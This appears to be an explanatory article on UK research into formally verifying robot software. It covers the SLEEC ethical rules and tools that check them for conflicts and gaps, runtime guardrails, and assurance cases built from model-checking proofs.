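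Checking the designs took 14 seconds for the drone and about 14 minutes for the dressing robot. These times are acceptable during development, but they suggest that norms covering much longer periods could be difficult to check. Consent, for example, may need renewing only after days or weeks, while the tool counts time in seconds. A larger time unit would help when all the deadlines are long, but it would help less when some rules involve seconds and others involve days.

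The experts found the language intuitive and liked seeing problems one pair at a time. They wanted clearer explanations of what caused a conflict, and they had to reword some rules because the language had no way to require two events in one response. York researchers have since built a tool that uses a large language model to help people understand and fix such problems.

The work shows that lawyers and ethicists can write these rules and that the tool finds inconsistencies in them. But with only five experts and two robots, it is too small to show how much the tool would help on a real project. The researchers checked only seven rules against designs and did not test whether a physical robot followed them.

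### A rule that denied help

Calinescu and colleagues describe a care robot that must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call. An unresponsive person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for them. The pairwise check does not look for this kind of flaw, in which a rule defeats part of the robot's purpose without necessarily contradicting another rule.

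A group led from the University of Toronto developed LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that can detect this, and presented it in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024). Cavalcanti co-authored the paper, and its acknowledgements include both nodes' grants. The tool translates the whole rule set into a form of first-order logic, which can express statements about all events of a kind or about at least one. A solver then looks for a sequence of events that satisfies the resulting formula.

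Let *L(R)* be the set of all sequences that the rules *R* allow. Users can describe a purpose *P* that the robot must be able to fulfil, and a concern *C*, meaning a behaviour it must avoid. The rules are too restrictive if

*L(R)* ∩ *L(P)* = ∅,

so that no permitted sequence fulfils the purpose. They are insufficient if

*L(R)* ∩ *L(C)* ≠ ∅,

so that the robot could obey every rule and still do what people were worried about. Suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It has to leave within 25 minutes, so the rules are too restrictive if its purpose includes staying with the user for 30.

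For the care robot, the relevant purpose is to get help for an unresponsive person. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the ban only when the person is responsive. The robot then needs a way to tell, such as asking whether the person is okay and waiting for a reply. The tool could find the flaw only because someone had thought of the unresponsive person and stated this purpose. The ability to examine many rules together was not crucial, because the flaw was in a single rule.

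Finding other flaws can require examining the whole set of rules. Suppose one rule says that a request to open the curtains must immediately produce a signal, and another says that the curtains must be open within 20 minutes of the signal. Together, they make a third rule redundant if it allows 30 minutes from the request for the curtains to open. Neither rule does so alone, so a pairwise check would miss the redundancy.

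A repair can also resolve only part of a conflict. The care robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, which conflicts with the ban on calling for a person who has fallen and refuses help. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This works if the fall comes first. But suppose the smoke alarm comes first, and the robot has not yet called when the person falls 90 seconds later and refuses help. The robot must then call within 30 seconds but is banned from calling for 60 seconds, which is still a conflict by the 2025 definition. They would have the robot's software give the smoke alarm priority, but the revised rules do not include that priority.

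Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, driverless cars and a system for protecting forests from disease. It found 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 genuine gaps, where the rules failed to prevent a listed concern. It also reported 6 spurious gaps, because some concerns were too general. Checking each system took less than a minute on a laptop.

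The writers had already reviewed their rules by hand, so the number of gaps suggests that careful people often leave rule sets incomplete. But some of the paper's co-authors wrote all the rules and judged the results, although they were kept separate from those who built the tool. The method also misses some kinds of conflict. It analyses only the rules, so engineers still need a conformance check like York's to find out whether a design follows them.

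### What "unless" means

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the rules into classical logic. A robot can then use standard reasoning software to work out its obligations from what it observes. For a rule with trigger *C₀*, response *O₀* and two defeaters, the translation is

(*C₀* and not *C₁*) implies *O₀*

(*C₀* and *C₁* and not *C₂*) implies *O₁*

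(*C₀* and *C₁* and *C₂*) implies *O₂*.

In the classical translation, the later defeater, *C₂*, matters only if *C₁* also holds, whereas in York's translation it takes priority whether or not *C₁* holds. Suppose the drone's camera starts when the temperature is 40°C and nobody is nearby. Under York's translation, the drone doesn't have to do anything, because the temperature is above 35°C. Under the classical translation, it must sound its alarm, because nobody is nearby and so *C₁* is false. A developer who moved the rule unchanged from one system to the other could therefore change the drone's behaviour.

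The classical version is simpler and works with widely available software, but it leaves out time limits. Troquard and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a set of rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every set. This may matter little in practice, since York's researchers expect a robot to have tens of rules, not hundreds.

Both versions treat each condition as true or false once the measures are known. York's language can rank a user's distress on a scale, but the rule still needs a cut-off. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, and illustrate the approach with a case study.

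### Situations without a rule

Alan Turing argued in 1950 that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to know when a rule set is sufficient. They respond that developers can identify defeaters systematically, and that researchers need to develop ways for people to agree on which values take priority and when to stop adding rules. They regard cancelling the robot as a good outcome if people cannot agree on the rules.

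This reply largely accepts Turing's point. A finite set of rules can still prevent harms that people foresee, which is useful even if the set is incomplete. But LEGOS-SLEEC can find gaps only for the concerns its users have listed, so finding no gaps does not show that the list is complete.

### Applying the rules while the robot runs

Developers may not know a user's preferences or culture until the robot is in use. Calinescu and colleagues propose "guardrails", software that monitors the robot's decisions and blocks those that break a rule. Because the guardrails are separate from the rest of the software, developers can update them without fully retraining the robot. York researchers have also begun to study how a robot could adapt its planned tasks to norms. Maintaining the guarantees established during development while the norms change remains an open problem.

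*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, built in Italy and Germany. It monitors the robot's situation, works out which obligations apply and sends the robot the corresponding tasks. Developers can load new rules while the robot is running.

The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetes patients with exercise and diet. In 750 simulated cases, the system always chose the expected obligation, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. But the researchers supplied the conditions directly instead of using the robot's sensors. The test therefore shows that the software applied the rules correctly, but not that a robot would notice when a patient is unwell.

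The system follows the classical reading of "unless", which affects what the robot does. When a patient stops exercising, one rule has the robot suspend the session and alert a nurse if the exercises have caused a physical problem, but only if the patient has also done too few repetitions and has already received encouragement. Under York's reading, the physical problem alone would be enough to trigger the rule. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program.

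## Where does the work fit in UK efforts to assure autonomous systems?

Before a robot starts work near people, someone usually has to explain why it is safe enough, and a proof about its software can only be part of that explanation. Safety engineers set it out in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A very small one for the firefighting drone might read:

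- Claim: the control software sends the drone home whenever its battery falls below a fifth of its charge.
- Argument: a RoboChart model describes the software's decisions, and a model checker can search every behaviour of that model.
- Evidence: FDR searched the model and found no behaviour that breaks the requirement.

The model-checking result appears on the last line. It does not show that the battery gauge is accurate, or that a fifth of a charge is enough to get home in a strong wind. A full case would need separate claims about both, supported by measurements and flight tests.

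Engineers often draw larger cases as diagrams, for example in Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly developed in 1998. They break down a broad goal at the top, such as "Control System is acceptably safe to operate", into smaller goals until evidence can support each one directly. The diagram also records assumptions. A typical one, which no model checker can confirm, is that the engineers have identified all the hazards.

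### Putting proofs into the argument

Engineers have usually run their proofs separately and cited the results in the assurance case afterwards. If the software then changes and nobody repeats the proof, the case rests on evidence about an old version. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (2026), Fang Yan, Simon Foster, Cavalcanti, Ibrahim Habli and James Baxter, who all work at York, describe a way to connect the proofs to the assurance case. The Verifiability Node's grant was one of several that paid for the research.

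The running example is a robot that searches for dangerous gases. One requirement is that it must record an obstacle's location within one time unit of detecting the obstacle. An engineer enters this into a sentence template in Kapture, a requirements tool from the company D-RisQ, using the event names from the RoboChart model. A program turns the sentence into an assertion in the checker's language. RoboTool then checks the model against the assertion using FDR, PRISM or Isabelle, depending on the property. Each requirement is linked to the claim it supports in the assurance case, so another program can put the result in the right place and remove any earlier evidence there.

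Failed checks go into the case too, although the engineer has to return to the checker to find out what went wrong. People still have to attach the results of Isabelle proofs by hand.

Yan and colleagues tried the method on four robots, with 12 assertions in all. One robot delivers mail between eight offices and returns to a charging station. It starts with 20 units of charge and uses one for each move. Its probability of running out of power must be below 0.5 at each office. PRISM confirmed this requirement for each of the eight offices separately, taking about 40 to 44 seconds per office on a model with 643,972 states.

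That requirement is weak because a robot with a 12% chance of running flat at each of the eight offices would meet it, even though its chance of running flat somewhere could be as high as 96%. Another requires only that some path exists on which the robot never gets stuck, so one lucky run would be enough. The tools checked both requirements correctly, but neither requirement gives much support to the case's top claim, that the robot will deliver the mail.

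The painting robot uses high voltage to charge paint particles, and a spark could start a fire, so the controller must set the target voltage to zero when its 24-volt supply fails. Under the template, when the power goes off, the zero setting "shall also be seen". FDR checks only that no other event comes between the two, so a controller that froze when the power failed and never sent the zero would pass. A deadlock check would catch the freeze, but the four assertions for this robot did not include one. The authors plan to add refinement checks that also cover refusals, which would help to detect such a failure.

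The automated steps that the authors added took less than 0.7 seconds for each robot. From their own experience, the authors estimate that fitting a requirement to a template takes 5 to 10 minutes. They estimate that an expert working by hand needs 3 to 10 minutes to write an assertion and another 1 to 2 to update the assurance case, for a total of 4 to 12 minutes per requirement. The method therefore saves an expert little time on a new case. It should help more when the software changes often or when the engineers cannot write CSP. The estimates exclude the time needed to build the RoboChart model.

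To test accuracy, the authors compared generated assertions with ones experts had written for earlier studies, and the checkers returned the same results for both. However, the largest model had only 25 states and 35 transitions, and there has not yet been an industrial-scale trial.

### Methods, guidance and standards

Habli is also research director of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which works on the wider argument that such proofs are part of. The University of York runs the Centre with Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. The Foundation's page *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, but also describes the Centre as a £10 million partnership. The Centre's staff publish free practical guidance for anyone who develops, regulates or studies autonomous systems.

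The node's job was to develop verification methods, which complement the Centre's guidance. A company building a hospital robot could use the guidance to plan its safety argument, and RoboChart to produce evidence for the claims about control software. But the guidance is useful to many more developers, because they can follow it without using formal verification.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy is also closer to government. Its director, John McDermid, has advised the Department for Transport on self-driving vehicles and the Health and Safety Executive on regulating AI, according to the Centre's *Our team* page. Calinescu and Getir Yaman, who worked on the SLEEC rules, belong to the Centre. Cavalcanti is not listed in its leadership or academic teams, but she and Calinescu supervise one of its research students, Annabelle Partis, who studies how robots can respect social and ethical norms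 under uncertainty.

Mousavi and colleagues report that the node helped design two standards for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). P7001 covers transparency, or how far people can find out what an autonomous system is doing and why, and P7009 covers fail-safe design, which limits the harm when a system goes wrong. Michael Fisher of Manchester co-wrote a 2021 paper on the development of P7009, and his colleague Louise Dennis co-wrote one on P7001 the same year. Cavalcanti was not an author of either paper, so there is no good reason to credit her personally with the standards.

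### Partners and products

Companies and public bodies have worked with RoboStar for years, but none of the examples below amounts to use in a deployed product.

Mark Chattington, an engineer at the defence and aerospace company Thales, was an early partner. He worked part-time with the York team until December 2022 on a Royal Academy of Engineering fellowship. RoboStar described his subject as the design and verification of robots with "humans in the loop", and he worked with Cade McCall, a York psychologist. The fellowship is some evidence of Thales's interest in the research, but not of a product.

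The UK Atomic Energy Authority has gone further in paying for research. Its centre for remote handling, RACE, offered a PhD studentship with RoboStar on robots for gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which people handle dangerous materials. In December 2025 RoboStar advertised another jointly funded PhD, on robots that manipulate hazardous substances, to start in September 2026. The setting suits formal verification because a mistake could have very serious consequences and the workspace is more controlled than a street. But a student starting in 2026 is unlikely to finish before 2029, and turning the thesis into a working glovebox robot would need further work.

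ClearSy, a French company, came closer to putting the methods on real equipment. In 2025 its engineer Thierry Lecomte and researchers from York and Brazil taught a course on their joint work, which used RoboStar technology to implement a firefighting drone on ClearSy's safety platform. The work shows that the models can be used to produce software for a company's hardware. The course announcement does not mention a fire service or customer.

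The painting robot in the 2026 paper also comes from industry. Researchers at the University of Agder in Norway used RoboTool to model its high-voltage controller and analyse its safety. An industrial design is a harder test than an invented example, but the manufacturer had not adopted the tools for its own development.

The University of York made RoboStar a formal research centre in 2024, announcing the change that March in *RoboStar Hub made a Research Centre* (2024). To celebrate, RoboStar arranged an industry exhibition for September, with planned speakers from Thales, ClearSy, D-RisQ, the Atomic Energy Authority, Shadow Robot, Jacobs and other organisations. The new status gave the group a more permanent home, and the list of speakers shows how many organisations were willing to discuss the work, but neither shows how many used it.

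The European project RoboSAPIENS applies the methods to adaptive robots, which are harder to verify. These robots typically monitor their surroundings, analyse the data, make a new plan and carry it out. Cavalcanti told The Next Web in April 2024 that this loop lacks a step to verify "whether certified guarantees, of safety or trustworthiness, are kept when plans change". She gave the example of a mobile robot that finds a door closed and needs to update its map, but should delay this if it is attending to someone's urgent needs.

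RoboSAPIENS has €7.5 million of European funding. It allots 81 person-months over three years to verification theory and prototype tools, and York leads that work. The 2026 paper could contribute here, because its authors suggest that a robot's software could update the assurance case as part of deciding whether a proposed change is safe. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the project will demonstrate its results only up to "TRL4", the technology readiness level for validation in a laboratory. Companies can license the technology but would have to develop it further before selling a product.

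Most recently, on 9 October 2026, RoboStar announced a Manchester team led by Dennis, who had worked with Cavalcanti in the Verifiability Node. Dennis studies programs that choose their actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and has published work that combines such programs with RoboChart. The team's plans include assurance and the modelling of these beliefs, desires and intentions. The expansion is academic, but it is also one of the clearest signs that a collaboration within the node has continued.

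### Should robots be engineered like buildings?

Cavalcanti has argued for this in talks and interviews for years. On RoboStar's website, she says that its technology should give software engineering the "same standing as traditional engineering disciplines", with models and mathematics supporting every stage from simulation to evidence of quality. She explained this further in Scientific Computing World's *Designing laboratory robots*, an interview from about March 2025. She said that most people who develop a new robot begin by writing code, but programming should come last. They should begin with a model, check it, and generate the code and tests from it. Using the same code in simulation and on the robot would also remove a source of errors.

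Cavalcanti compares this to civil engineering. Before a building goes up, an engineer can work out from the pipe sizes and water flow whether a tap will work well enough. Likewise, a roboticist could prove, before the robot is built, that its software will not freeze. Freezing is more dangerous in a robot than in a laptop, because a robot that freezes on a hospital staircase may fall on someone.

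The comparison is persuasive for control software, where work on the underwater vehicle and the TurtleBot has already shown what proofs can do. It is weaker for the robot as a whole, because water in a pipe behaves in well-understood ways, while people may step in front of a laboratory robot or move its instruments. When asked whether proof could replace testing, Cavalcanti said no, because robots wear out and their surroundings are unpredictable. Robot Talk (2022), a podcast on which she was a guest, likewise presented RoboStar's approach as a complement to current practice. But starting with models would be a large change for a team that now starts with code.

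Cost is an obvious objection to verification. Mousavi and colleagues refer to "prohibitively high verification costs", which they hoped the verified autonomy store would reduce. But testing can be expensive too. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) consider a requirement of less than one accident per million hours of driving, and point out that collecting enough data on the road would mean running unverified vehicles for a long time. Dennis, Fisher and a researcher from Thales were among the co-authors, and the node's grant supported the work.

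If accidents happen at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that *r* is below one per million hours, a team needs about 3 million hours without an accident, because *e*^(−3) is about 0.05. Running day and night, one vehicle would take more than 340 years to drive that long, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about four months. Proofs about the software can rule out some causes of accidents before this driving starts, but they cannot establish the accident rate, which also depends on sensors, roads and other people. Leahy and colleagues also warn that designers cannot model features of the environment that they do not know about.

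Expertise is scarce as well. Yan and colleagues call the need for specialists to write formal properties a major obstacle to automation. Their templates reduce that need, but an engineer still has to understand the RoboChart model, and someone has to build that model first. RoboStar has responded with training, including a four-day summer school in 2026. That may be enough for a nuclear laboratory or an aerospace company, but it will do less for a small robotics firm with no time to learn a new modelling language.

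Building rules also require civil engineers to do their calculations, while most roboticists face no such requirement. The nearest equivalent for robots is the assurance case. Yan and colleagues note that safety standards often require one, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and the Ministry of Defence's Def Stan 00-55, though not every safety-related field does. A developer can support many of the claims in an assurance case with tests, simulations or experience in service, so requiring one is different from requiring a proof.

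British law on self-driving vehicles takes a similar approach. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 measures their safety against that of careful and competent human drivers, and does not itself require a mathematical proof. It leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and it is unclear whether any UK rule made in 2025 or 2026 requires one. Without such a rule, a company has to decide for itself whether finding faults earlier is worth the cost of the models.
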